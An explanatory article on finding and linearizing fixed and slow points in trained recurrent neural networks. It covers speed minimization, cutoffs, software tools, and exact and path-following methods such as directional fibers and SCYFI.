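# Fixed points, slow points and linearization in the analysis of trained recurrent networks

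## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network with feedback connections, so its activity at each moment depends on its activity a moment earlier as well as on the current input. Engineers and neuroscientists train such networks on tasks that unfold in time, such as predicting the next symbol in a string or remembering which signal came last. Training adjusts the connection weights until the outputs are correct, but it does not specify how the network should produce them. Reading through the million weights of a thousand-unit network will not reveal how it does so.

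Fixed-point analysis treats a trained recurrent network as a dynamical system, which is a state plus a rule for how the state changes. The analyst finds the states where motion stops or nearly stops, then works out the much simpler motion close to each of them.

### States, trajectories and fixed points

The state of a network is the vector of all the unit activities that it carries from one step to the next. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural computation, give the property that matters: together with the present input, the state determines the future, and the earlier history adds nothing. If time runs in steps, the network is an update rule

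xₜ₊₁ = G(xₜ, uₜ),

where x is the state, u the input and G a function that depends on the weights. If time runs continuously, it is a differential equation

dx/dt = F(x, u),

where F gives the velocity of the state. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, the paper that set out the method in its present form, used the continuous version

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Jᵢₖ h(xₖ) + Σₖ Bᵢₖ uₖ.

The first term makes the activity of unit i leak away. The other units raise or lower it through the recurrent weights J, and the inputs through the weights B. The function h, usually S-shaped, turns a unit's activity into a firing rate. This function makes the network nonlinear, so its behaviour differs from one region of state space to another. Some authors apply the S-shaped function to the whole sum instead of to each unit, but Beer (2021) points out in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local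 Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* that a change of variables turns one form into the other.

Simulating a continuous network in short time steps of length Δt turns it into a discrete network, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + Δt F(xₜ, uₜ). With Δt = 1, the leak term −xₜ in F cancels the xₜ outside it, which leaves the plain update xₜ₊₁ = J h(xₜ) + B uₜ.

A network of N units has an N-dimensional state space, in which every possible state is a point and a run of the network traces out a trajectory. Each new input value changes the rule of motion, so researchers usually keep the input constant during the analysis, at a value that later sections call the held input. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for networks that read strings of symbols, treating each network as a set of dynamical systems, one per symbol.

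With the input constant, a fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so that G(x, u) = x, or F(x, u) = 0. Its type depends on what happens beside it. If all nearby trajectories converge to the point, it is an attractor, and the states whose trajectories end there make up its basin. If they all move away, it is a repeller. A saddle attracts along some directions and repels along others. (Attractors need not be points: a limit cycle, an isolated closed trajectory that the system repeats, can attract its neighbours too.)

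Saddles are very important, even though a network subject to any noise will never come to rest on one. A saddle with a single repelling direction can collect trajectories from a large volume of state space and then, as Sussillo and Barak describe, send them to two different attractors depending on which way they leave along that direction. This makes it a reasonable model of a choice between two options.

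### The linear approximation

Near a fixed point, a complicated F becomes simple. Take a candidate state p and a small displacement δ away from it. The Taylor expansion of the velocity is

F(p + δ) = F(p) + A δ + (terms in δ² and higher).

Here A is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at p. Its entry in row i and column j, ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which the velocity of unit i changes with the activity of unit j. At a fixed point F(p) = 0, so if δ is small enough to ignore its square, the dynamics reduce to the linear system dδ/dt = A δ.

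Sussillo and Barak require the linear term in the expansion around p to be larger than both the constant F(p) and the second-order term. At a fixed point the constant is zero, so the displacement δ only needs to be small. At a slow point, where F(p) is tiny but not zero, the approximation can still hold in a ring around the point, where δ is large enough for the linear term to exceed the constant but small enough for it to exceed the second-order term.

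For the network equation above, the Jacobian has entries Jᵢⱼ h′(xⱼ), with 1 subtracted on the diagonal. This is the weight matrix with each column multiplied by the slope of the sending unit's S-curve, minus the identity matrix. A unit on the flat part of its curve has a slope near zero, so small changes in it have almost no effect on the others. The same weights therefore give different linear systems at different states, which is a good part of why inspecting the weights does not reveal the computation.

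An eigenvector of A is a direction v that A only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that A v = λ v, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A displacement that starts along v stays along v and has size proportional to e^(λt), so it decays if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs and describe rotation, and their real part sets the rate of growth or decay. Most matrices have a full set of N eigenvectors, in which case any small displacement is a sum of components along them, called modes, that evolve independently. These are right eigenvectors. Left eigenvectors, covered later, determine how much a disturbance excites each mode.

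A fixed point of a differential equation is an attractor if every eigenvalue of its linearization has a negative real part (Braun, 2021, *State space analysis*, lecture notes). One eigenvalue with a positive real part makes it unstable. In discrete time, each step multiplies a mode by its eigenvalue λ, so the fixed point is an attractor if |λ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue. If |λ| is below 1 for some eigenvalues and above 1 for others, the fixed point is a saddle.

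The discrete rule is easy to check in a network of one unit, because its Jacobian is a single slope. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, considered a unit whose next value is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of z = 10h − 5, where h is now the unit's current value. It has three fixed points, near 0.007, at 0.5 and near 0.993. The slope at the middle one is 2.5, so the unit moves away from it. The slope at the outer two is about 0.07, so the unit settles there within a few steps. With a negative weight, the slope is also negative, and the unit alternates between the two sides of the middle fixed point, moving closer to it or farther away depending on how steep the curve is.

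### A saddle between two attractors

A two-variable example from Sussillo and Barak shows the whole procedure on a system small enough to do by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂.

At a fixed point, both right-hand sides are zero. The first is zero when x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1, and the second is zero when x₂ = x₁/2. The fixed points are therefore (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2).

The Jacobian has first row (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and second row (1/2, −1). At the origin the rows are (0, 1) and (1/2, −1), and the eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0, which gives λ = (−1 ± √3)/2, or about 0.37 and −1.37. One is positive and one negative, so the origin is a saddle. The corresponding eigenvectors are about (1, 0.37) and (1, −1.37). A small displacement along the first doubles about every 1.9 time units, and one along the second halves about every 0.5 time units.

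At (1, 1/2) the Jacobian has rows (−1, 0) and (1/2, −1). The entry above the diagonal is zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, both −1, and the point is an attractor. The Jacobian at (−1, −1/2) is identical. This matrix has only one eigenvector direction, so displacements do not split into two independent modes, but they still decay.

These numbers are enough to predict which of the two attractors a trajectory starting near the origin will reach. Close to the origin, the boundary between the basins runs along the saddle's attracting direction, (1, −1.37), so it passes very near (0.1, −0.137). A trajectory that starts just above the boundary, at (0.1, −0.1), ends at (1, 1/2), while one that starts below it, at (0.1, −0.2), ends at (−1, −1/2), even though x₁ is initially positive.

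In this case, we can also measure how far from the origin the approximation holds. Linearizing at the origin replaces the factor 1 − x₁² with 1. The true velocity of x₁ is 1 percent smaller than the linear one at x₁ = 0.1 and 25 percent smaller at x₁ = 0.5. At x₁ = 1 it is zero, while the linear solution keeps growing. The Jacobian at the origin does not show where a departing trajectory will stop. Finding that out requires the other fixed points and a way to establish which trajectories connect them, because local linearizations do not always combine into a correct global picture.

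### The hypothesis and where it came from

The method rests on the hypothesis that a trained network's computation can be inferred from its fixed and slow points and the linear dynamics around them. Sussillo and Barak made the more modest proposal that linearizing around such points, near the trajectories the network typically follows, can give insight into its mechanism. A network could in principle compute in regions where its state changes quickly, far from any fixed point. No general theorem rules this out for trained networks, so support for the hypothesis has to come from studies of individual networks.

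Sussillo and Barak's clearest example is a network of 1,000 units trained to store three bits. Each of three inputs sends occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse. The trained network had eight attractors, one for each combination of bits, and saddles between them. As they weakened a pulse that would normally flip one bit, the network's trajectory passed closer to a saddle, as expected if the saddle governs the switch. They had not designed any of this into the network. They also found two fixed points that each had four repelling directions and no obvious use, so a fixed point is not necessarily part of the mechanism.

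Much of the idea of explaining a trained network this way comes from work in the 1990s on networks small enough to plot. Beer (1995), in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out to map the behaviour of circuits of one and two neurons. Others trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an exact rule, because the computation a correct solution must perform is known in advance.

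The simplest such languages need only a finite-state machine, a device with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For these languages, the hypothesis has something close to a proof. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the smallest machine that can perform it. If that machine has a loop, meaning that it stays in one state however often it reads the symbol a, the network must stay within the corresponding region through an unlimited run of a's, despite noise at every step. As Tiňo and colleagues summarize the theorem, the network's state space must then contain an attracting set. In their experiments, such loops appeared as attracting fixed points.

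Counting is harder, as in recognizing the strings aⁿbⁿ, which consist of n a's followed by n b's. No finite-state machine can recognize them all, because n has no upper limit. Wiles and Elman trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in such strings. They found oscillations, although they had expected a unit whose activity rose with each a. During the a's, one unit's activity spiralled in towards a fixed point, and during the b's, the other's spiralled out for the same number of steps. The solution was fragile. After two million training inputs, four of 20 networks handled strings up to n = 12 and one reached n = 18, but after three million none got beyond n = 11.

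Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, explained the principle with a counter that has one variable z, starting at 0. Each a halves the distance between z and 1, and each b doubles it. Reading aaabbb takes z through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and back to 0, which signals the end of the string. The point z = 1 is fixed under both symbols, with eigenvalue 1/2 under a and 2 under b. Rodriguez and Wiles then computed Jacobians at the fixed points of a trained five-unit network, separately for each input symbol, and found the same arrangement. The symbol that counts up had an attracting point, the symbol that counts down had a saddle, and the dominant eigenvalues were inverses of each other, or nearly so. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, gave the full-length account of such counters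 for a simpler language.

The network stores the count as its distance from the fixed point, and the eigenvalues make counting down take as many steps as counting up. This makes the solution delicate, because after 20 a's the distance in the one-variable counter is about a millionth, and any noise larger than that destroys the count. Rodriguez and Wiles acknowledge that a finite network cannot process these languages with a margin for error, whereas a memory held in an attractor survives small disturbances.

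All of these analyses relied on the networks having very few units. Wiles and Elman called extending the analysis to larger networks a major challenge, and even the worked circuits in Beer's 2021 paper have no more than four neurons. In a network of a thousand units, nobody can plot the state space and look for saddles. Simulation does not find them either, because running the dynamics forward leads to attractors and running them backward leads to repellers. To find saddles as well, Sussillo and Barak turned the search into an optimization problem in which they minimized the speed of the state.

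## Finding fixed and slow points by minimizing speed

Sussillo and Barak assigned a single number to every state x,

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²,

which is half the squared length of the velocity there, like the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of one. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. In a discrete network, the one-step displacement G(x, u) − x takes the place of the velocity. Looking for fixed points then means looking for the lowest values of q, which general-purpose optimization software can do even with a thousand variables.

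### Why the search finds saddles

A simulation that starts near a saddle eventually leaves it unless it starts exactly on the attracting directions, because any small component along the repelling direction grows. Running time backwards reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so the state leaves along the directions that were attracting instead.

The value of q depends on the length of the velocity, not its direction. At a displacement δ from a fixed point, the velocity is about A δ, so q is about ½ |A δ|². Along an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue λ, this equals ½ λ² |δ|², which doesn't depend on the sign of λ. A direction that repels with λ = 0.5 therefore gives the same upward curve as one that attracts with λ = −0.5. Around any fixed point, whether an attractor, a saddle or a repeller, q curves upward in every direction as long as no eigenvalue is exactly zero.

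In the two-variable system from the previous section,

q = ½ [(1 − x₁²)² x₂² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²].

At the state (0.2, 0.1) the velocity is (0.096, 0), so q is ½ × 0.096², or about 0.0046. The dynamics carry this state away from the saddle at the origin and eventually to the attractor at (1, 1/2), but descending q from the same state leads to the saddle. Descent cannot reach either attractor because it never raises q, and every path from this state to an attractor crosses a ridge where q is at least 0.013. The lowest passes over the ridge are near x₁ = ±0.63. Descent from a state farther along the trajectory, near (0.9, 0.4), ends at the attractor, so the point found depends on where the search starts.

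### Gradients and curvature

To descend, an optimizer needs the gradient of q, which is the transposed Jacobian times the velocity:

∇q = Aᵀ F, or ∂q/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ) Fₖ.

At (0.2, 0.1) the Jacobian has rows (−0.04, 0.96) and (0.5, −1), so the gradient is about (−0.004, 0.092). The first steps of descent therefore lower x₂ and barely change x₁. The gradient is zero at every fixed point and wherever Aᵀ maps a nonzero velocity to zero. A later section covers the nonzero minima of q that result from the second case.

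Plain gradient descent can be slow, because q often curves much more in some directions than in others. Its matrix of second derivatives is

∂²q/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σₖ (∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂Fₖ/∂xⱼ) + Σₖ Fₖ ∂²Fₖ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The second sum takes a lot of computation, and it shrinks to zero with F as the search approaches a fixed point. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops it and keeps the first sum, which is the matrix AᵀA. At the saddle in the example, AᵀA has eigenvalues of about 2.13 and 0.12, so the curvature is about 18 times as large in one direction as in the other. A gradient step small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep direction makes little progress in the shallow one.

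The Gauss–Newton method corrects for this by solving AᵀA s = −Aᵀ F for the step s. From (0.2, 0.1), one full step reaches about (−0.018, −0.009), and a second comes within 0.00002 of the saddle. Sussillo and Barak supplied a standard MATLAB optimizer with q, its gradient and AᵀA at each state.

### From a trained network to a list of points

The analyst first runs the trained network on its task and records the states it passes through, then picks some of those states as starting points for the search and holds the input constant. A later section covers how to choose the input value. For the three-bit memory network, Sussillo and Barak ran every transition that flips one bit and drew 600 states at random from those trajectories.

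The optimizer then minimizes q from each starting state. Its settings differ between programs. For example, canns, a Python library with a fixed-point finder written in JAX, draws 1,024 starting states by default, uses a target q of 10⁻¹² and allows at most 5,000 iterations. Some runs will stall or run out of iterations before reaching the target, but they can still contribute a point if their final q is below a looser threshold of 10⁻⁸.

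Descent sometimes finds outliers, which are fixed points in distant parts of state space that the network never visits. By default, canns discards points that are too far away because, even if they are real fixed points, they are unlikely to affect the trajectories under study. For studying how the network behaves under unusual inputs or large disturbances, it is useful to turn the filter off and examine the points it was removing.

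Many runs end at nearly the same point, so the program has to merge duplicates. In canns, two results count as duplicates if they are within 0.001 of each other, and the program keeps the one with the lower q. The distance includes both the state and the input, so a state that is fixed under two clearly different inputs appears twice.

Merging can leave several copies of the same fixed point in the list when a network has slow directions. Suppose the state moves by only 1 percent of its displacement per step along some direction. A result with q = 10⁻⁸ moves by about 0.00014 per step, so it could be 0.014 away from the true fixed point along that direction, which is 14 times the merging distance. The problem is worse on a line attractor, because descent stops wherever q first falls below the cutoff. The number of "distinct" points then depends mostly on the number of starts and the merging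 distance, so it should not be reported as a finding about the network.

The last step is to compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each surviving point. For the three-bit network, the 600 starts produced 26 distinct fixed points: eight attractors, 16 saddles with one repelling direction, and two points with four repelling directions. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by one bit, and Sussillo and Barak note that some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them. They contrast this with hand-designed networks for storing patterns, which do not have such redundant saddles.

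### How slow is slow enough

A numerical search almost never returns a q of exactly zero, so the analyst needs a cutoff. The previous section described the conditions for a useful linear approximation at a point p in words. As inequalities they are

|A δ| > |F(p)| and |A δ| > |½ δ F″(p) δ|,

where F″ stands for the second derivatives of F. A low q makes the right-hand side of the first inequality small. It has no bearing on the second, which depends on how strongly the dynamics curve, and Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that q captures only part of the conditions. They checked the rest separately for a 200-unit network that generates sine waves, whose trajectories run far from any fixed point. On all 51 trajectories, the linear term was at least twice the quadratic one.

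The first inequality can be hard to satisfy even when q is small. The speed at a point is √(2q), so q = 10⁻⁴ means a speed of about 0.014 per unit time. Along a direction where A preserves the length of a displacement, the linear term exceeds the constant term once the displacement is larger than 0.014. Along a slow direction, where A shrinks displacements to a hundredth of their length, the displacement has to exceed 1.4, and the second inequality may well fail at that size. Memory tasks usually depend on these slow directions, so a cutoff that is strict enough for the fast modes can be much too loose for the slow ones.

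A cutoff on q is easier to judge when converted into how far the state would drift during a task. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to report the average of its last two input pulses, which arrived 5 to 30 seconds apart. The network stored the two values on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. To map the sheet, they accepted points with q up to 10⁻⁴. At that cutoff, a state moving at constant velocity would drift by 0.42 in 30 seconds, which is a lot on a sheet only a few units across. To trace the slow flow along the sheet, they started simulations from points with q below 10⁻⁷. At that cutoff, the state would drift by only 0.013 in 30 seconds, which is negligible during a trial, but by a noticeable 0.45 over the 1,000 seconds of the simulation.

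For a third purpose, replacing the network with a series of linear systems, they collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. They describe this value as a compromise, because a lower cutoff makes each linear system more accurate but covers less of the sheet. No value of q separates slow points from fast ones in general, so a paper that gives a cutoff needs to explain what it means for the task.

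Cutoffs are also hard to compare between papers because the definition of q varies. When a continuous network is simulated in Euler steps of size a, the displacement in one step is a F, so q computed from displacements is a² times q computed from velocities. With a = 0.2, a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ on the displacement version is equivalent to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ on the velocity version. Leaving out the factor of one half doubles q. Averaging over units instead of summing divides q by N, so in a network of 1,000 units, a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ on the averaged q would permit a speed of 0.45.

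Three recent studies show how much these choices differ. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) analyses networks that sort voice-assistant requests into seven categories. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues, 2025) trains networks on working-memory tasks while pushing their connections towards patterns taken from brain scans of people with and without schizophrenia. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) trains networks to switch between rhythms of different frequencies. All three compute q from one-step displacements.

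| Study | Starting states | Definition of q | Cutoff | Motion per step at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | more than 25,000 | with the half | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00014 |
| Abulikemu and colleagues | 1,000 per memory period and task | with the half | slowest 100 points; on average about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ in the two periods | about 0.0017 |
| Yamaguti and Nakamura | 6 per rhythm | without the half | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 |

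The cutoff in the first study is easy to defend because a state at the cutoff would drift only about 0.003 over a 20-word request, while the attractors lay 3.7 to 4.7 from the origin on average. Yamaguti and Nakamura's cutoff hardly mattered, because their search reached values of q below 10⁻¹⁸.

Abulikemu and colleagues used a relative cutoff, which is harder to interpret. Keeping the slowest 100 of about 1,000 candidates always yields 100 points, even in a network that has no truly slow ones. They tested whether networks hold memories more stably when their brain-derived patterns have a wider range, meaning a sharper division between sensory and association areas. Networks with a wider range had smaller leading eigenvalues at their slow points (correlations of −0.42 and −0.38 in the two memory periods), but they also had lower speed cutoffs (−0.26 and −0.23), so the points being compared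 differed in how close they were to being fixed. Repeating the comparison with one absolute cutoff for every network would show how much of the difference in eigenvalues remains.

Numerical precision limits how low q can go. By default, canns uses 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds a number slightly above one with an error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. In a network of 1,000 units with values of that size, rounding alone can leave q near 2 × 10⁻¹², above the program's target of 10⁻¹². In 64-bit arithmetic, the corresponding limit is around 6 × 10⁻³⁰, close to the tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ that Sussillo and Barak used for the three-bit network. They concede that even their two best minima on the sheet of slow points, with q of around 10⁻²¹, might not be true fixed points, though a difference that small has no practical effect.

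### Where to start and what a sample can miss

Suppose descent leads to a particular saddle from one in every thousand states the network visits. With 600 independent starts, the chance of missing it is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 55 percent. With 10,000, the chance is below 1 in 20,000. In practice it is higher, because neighbouring states on a trajectory are nearly identical and usually descend to the same point. Finding a fixed point from only one start suggests that the search may have missed others.

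A search from a few starting points can miss fixed points, as happened in a study by Yamaguti and Nakamura. They searched one of their networks for the fixed points behind two of its rhythms, with the input set to zero for both. For each rhythm, they started from the network's average activity and from five perturbed copies of it, about 0.1 away in a 100-dimensional space. All six starts for one rhythm led to the same fixed point, and all six for the other led to a different one. Since the input was the same, both points belong to the same dynamical system, and each set of starts missed the point that the other found. Yamaguti and Nakamura conclude only that each fixed point is isolated in its own neighbourhood. This is enough to investigate which point each rhythm circles, but not to determine how many others the network has.

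Their starting point was well chosen, though, because the average of an oscillation lies inside the loop, where its unstable fixed point is likely to be, even if the network never goes there. Starting on the loop can also work. In the sine-wave network, Sussillo and Barak started from states on the oscillations and found a fixed point in the middle of each one. For the four slowest oscillations, they also found a second fixed point outside the loop.

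Adding more starting states does not help if they all come from the wrong part of the task. In the two-variable system, an analyst who recorded only the ends of trials would have only states near the two attractors. Descent from any number of these states would lead back to the attractors and miss the saddle on the boundary between their basins. The same could happen in a large network if the recorded trials include long periods of holding a memory but few switches between memories. Analysts can avoid this by deliberately sampling the switches, as Sussillo and Barak did, or by making some trials ambiguous so that the network spends longer near the boundary.

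Another option is to add random noise to the starting states, which canns supports but leaves off by default. The search then reaches regions that the recorded trajectories miss, but it also finds more fixed points that may play no part in the task. No amount of sampling proves that the list of fixed points is complete. In their four networks, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found between 7 and 21 fixed points from more than 25,000 starts. They are unlikely to have missed one that many requests pass close to, but they cannot rule out others elsewhere. Proving completeness takes a different kind of method, such as exact calculation or the path-following approach in Katz and Reggia's *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (2016). The next section covers both.

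### Software

Early implementations required the researcher to work out the derivatives of each type of network by hand. This is manageable for the simple network equation used so far, but tedious for networks with gates, which are extra units that control how much of the state to keep or overwrite. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) introduced an open-source toolbox that computes these derivatives by automatic differentiation, the same method used to compute gradients during training. Golub and Sussillo tested it on an LSTM, a type of gated network, with 16 units trained on the three-bit memory task. They found eight attractors, one per memory, with saddles between them, much as in the original network of 1,000 simpler units.

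The user supplies the trained network, a set of starting states and either one input for all of them or a separate input for each. For an LSTM, the starting states must include the memory cells as well as the unit activities, because both help determine the next step. A 16-unit LSTM therefore has a 32-dimensional state.

Golub and Sussillo wrote the toolbox for TensorFlow, and it now also supports PyTorch. It accepts any function in either library that maps an input and a state to the next state, provided the library can differentiate it. According to the copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder*, the toolbox does not support TensorFlow versions after 2.8, and its automated tests stopped working after package upgrades in 2022 and 2023, although the rest of the code should still run. A 2026 record from Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to 30 July 2024 and does not mark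 the project as archived. The toolbox is therefore usable but apparently not under active development.

Several other programs do the same job. The finder in canns works with models written in BrainPy, a library for simulating brain circuits, and returns the Jacobian with respect to the input as well as the state. BrainPy's own finder handles continuous and discrete systems and offers gradient descent or BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients. The PyTorch package rnntoolkit has the same default tolerances, iteration limit and merging distance as canns, but its initial learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is 0.0001, compared with 1 in canns. This difference could affect which runs finish within the limit of 5,000 iterations, so the settings belong in any published description of the method.

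The JAX package renn stops when the average loss over all the starting states falls below its tolerance. With 1,000 starts and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a single state could still have a loss of almost 10⁻³ when the search ends, if the others were close enough to zero. The user can catch such cases by checking the squared speed of each point, which the package returns. Its outlier filter removes points that have no other point nearby. This suits a line attractor, where genuine results lie close together, but it would delete an isolated saddle if the user set the distance too small. FixedPointFinder's test suite, which is now broken, used to guard against errors of this kind by running the search on networks whose fixed points its developers had already confirmed. Until someone repairs it, users can run a similar test by first trying their chosen settings on a small system with known fixed points,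 including at least one saddle.

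## Finding every fixed point: exact and path-following methods

A search from sampled states cannot prove that its list of fixed points is complete. This limitation applies to the search in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025), which repeatedly runs a root-finding routine from slightly perturbed states in the second half of random trials.

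Finding every fixed point requires extra structure in the network. For smooth networks, a curve passes through every fixed point, and a program can try to follow it. For networks of rectified linear units, the fixed points are solutions of linear equations, and in some cases a computer can solve all of these equations.

### Following a curve through the fixed points

Instead of looking for states with no velocity, Katz and Reggia look for states whose velocity lies along a chosen direction c. The directional fiber of c is the set of states where

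F(x) = αc

for some number α, which can be positive, negative or zero. This gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns (the N activities and α), so the solutions normally form a curve. A fixed point satisfies the equation with α = 0 whatever c is. Every fixed point therefore lies on every directional fiber, and a program that follows the curve can collect attractors, saddles and repellers alike by noting where α reaches zero.

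For c = (1, 0), the fiber of the two-variable system from the earlier sections is the straight line x₂ = x₁/2, because the velocity of x₂ has to be zero. Along this line, α = (1 − x₁²) x₁/2, which is zero at the three fixed points, x₁ = −1, 0 and 1. The state (0.2, 0.1) lies on the line. Descent on q from this state led back to the saddle, but following the line outwards leads to the attractor at (1, 1/2). On the way, q rises to about 0.019 as the path crosses the ridge that stops descent.

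The program has to measure progress along the curve instead of increasing α in small steps, because α stops rising at x₁ ≈ 0.58 and then falls. At the current point, it computes the tangent z, the direction in which x and α can change together while F(x) − αc stays at zero to first order. It then uses Newton's method to solve for a new point that satisfies F(x) = αc and lies a distance θ farther along z. It computes the tangent there and picks the sign that keeps it moving forward. Each Newton iteration solves a linear system of N + 1 equations, which takes time roughly proportional to N³. The number of steps depends on how long and how twisted the curve is, which nobody knows in advance.

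Katz and Reggia worked with networks whose velocity is F(x) = tanh(Jx) − x. The origin is always a fixed point, so it is a convenient place to start. All the fixed points have activities between −1 and 1, and a large α puts the state far outside that range, so the program can stop once α is large.

They proved that if the weight matrix J is invertible and the equations determine a unique tangent at the current point, their formula gives a step length for which Newton's method is certain to reach the same point as continuous motion along the curve. This prevents the program from jumping to another part of the curve or turning back.

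Even with safe steps, following a fiber can miss fixed points, because the fiber can consist of several separate pieces. For c = (1, −5), the fiber of the two-variable system is x₂ = −0.1x₁/(0.8 − x₁²), which breaks at x₁ ≈ ±0.89 into three pieces with one fixed point on each. Following the curve from the origin in either direction leads to infinity without reaching an attractor. Another choice of c may connect the pieces, as (1, 0) does here, but there is no general method for finding such a direction.

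In one of Katz and Reggia's 64-unit test networks, following a fiber found 694 fixed points that a baseline solver missed, and the baseline found 476 that the fiber missed. The baseline also returned slow points, which had to be separated from the fixed points for a fair comparison, so Katz and Reggia used a bound on rounding error to reject points that were certainly not fixed. Even if they had wrongly rejected all 86 of the baseline's borderline points, this would explain less than half of the fiber's lead of 218. The network has at least 1,170 fixed points, and neither method came close to finding them all, so it is better to run both and merge the results.

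### A count that can reveal missing points

For many smooth networks, a simple count can show that a list of fixed points is incomplete, but not that it is complete. If a network has a leak and a bounded activation function such as tanh, the leak outweighs the other terms far from the origin, so the velocity there points inwards. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem then implies that, if no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue, the points with an even number of repelling directions (including attractors, which have none) outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The total number of fixed points is therefore odd.

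Yamaguti and Nakamura found two fixed points in their rhythm-switching network with the input at zero. The total must be odd when no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue, so the network has at least one more unless one of these two is such a borderline case.

In the three-bit memory network, the search found ten even points (eight attractors and two points with four repelling directions) and 16 odd ones. There should be one more even point than odd, so the search missed at least seven even points. An idealized three-bit memory suggests where they might be. If its attractors were at the corners of a cube, it would have 12 saddles on the edges, six points with two repelling directions on the faces and one with three in the centre, for a total of 14 even points and 13 odd ones. The search started only from transitions that flip one bit, which run along the edges, so it could easily have missed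 points on the faces. The missing points don't undermine the explanation of how one bit flips, but they would matter for a study of how the network responds when two inputs pulse at once.

### Solving one region at a time

A rectified linear unit passes on positive activity unchanged and replaces negative activity with zero. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks of such units with the update

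xₜ₊₁ = L xₜ + W max(xₜ, 0) + b.

The diagonal matrix L sets how much of its own value each unit keeps, W holds the weights between units, and b is a constant that includes the effect of any held input. If we know which units are above zero, the max disappears. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit above zero and a 0 for each of the others. The update is then (L + WD)x + b, and the fixed point is

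x* = (I − L − WD)⁻¹ b.

This solution is a fixed point of the network only if the signs of its components match the pattern in D. Otherwise it is a virtual fixed point, which solves the equations of one region but lies in another, where different equations apply.

Take two units that inhibit each other. Each keeps half of its value, receives a constant input of 1 and subtracts the other's positive activity:

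x₁ → 0.5x₁ − max(x₂, 0) + 1
x₂ → 0.5x₂ − max(x₁, 0) + 1.

There are four patterns to check:

| Units assumed above zero | Solution | Signs match? | Eigenvalues of L + WD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (2/3, 2/3) | yes | 1.5 and −0.5 | saddle |
| first only | (2, −2) | yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | attractor |
| second only | (−2, 2) | yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | attractor |
| neither | (2, 2) | no | 0.5 and 0.5 | virtual |

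These four small calculations prove that the network has exactly three fixed points. They need no starting states and no cutoff on q. The matrix L + WD is the exact Jacobian throughout its region, so the linear description holds up to the region's border.

Checking every region can also prove that a network has no fixed points. For a single unit with the update 0.5x + max(x, 0) + 1, assuming a negative state gives x = 2, and assuming a positive state gives x = −2. Both solutions are virtual, so the unit has no fixed point and its activity grows without limit.

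If I − L − WD has no inverse, the region has either no fixed point or a continuous set of them, such as a line attractor. An exact solver can therefore identify a line attractor as a line, whereas a search by descent returns scattered points along it. Rounding can occasionally give the wrong sign to a solution that lies almost on a border.

The obstacle is that the number of regions doubles with each unit. A network with 20 units has about a million regions, which are easy to check, but one with 50 units has about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million per second.

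### Jumping between regions

Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points), avoids most of this work by using the virtual solutions. It picks a region at random and solves for the fixed point. If the signs match, it stores the point; otherwise it moves to the region where the virtual solution lies and solves again. In the two-unit example, starting in the region where neither unit is above zero gives the virtual solution (2, 2). This lies in the region where both units are above zero, so the algorithm solves there next and finds the saddle. After a set number of failures, it restarts from a new random region.

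The jumps can also cycle. With the single unit above, the search would alternate between the two regions until it reached its iteration limit. It would then return no fixed points, which is correct here, but reaching the limit does not prove that none exist.

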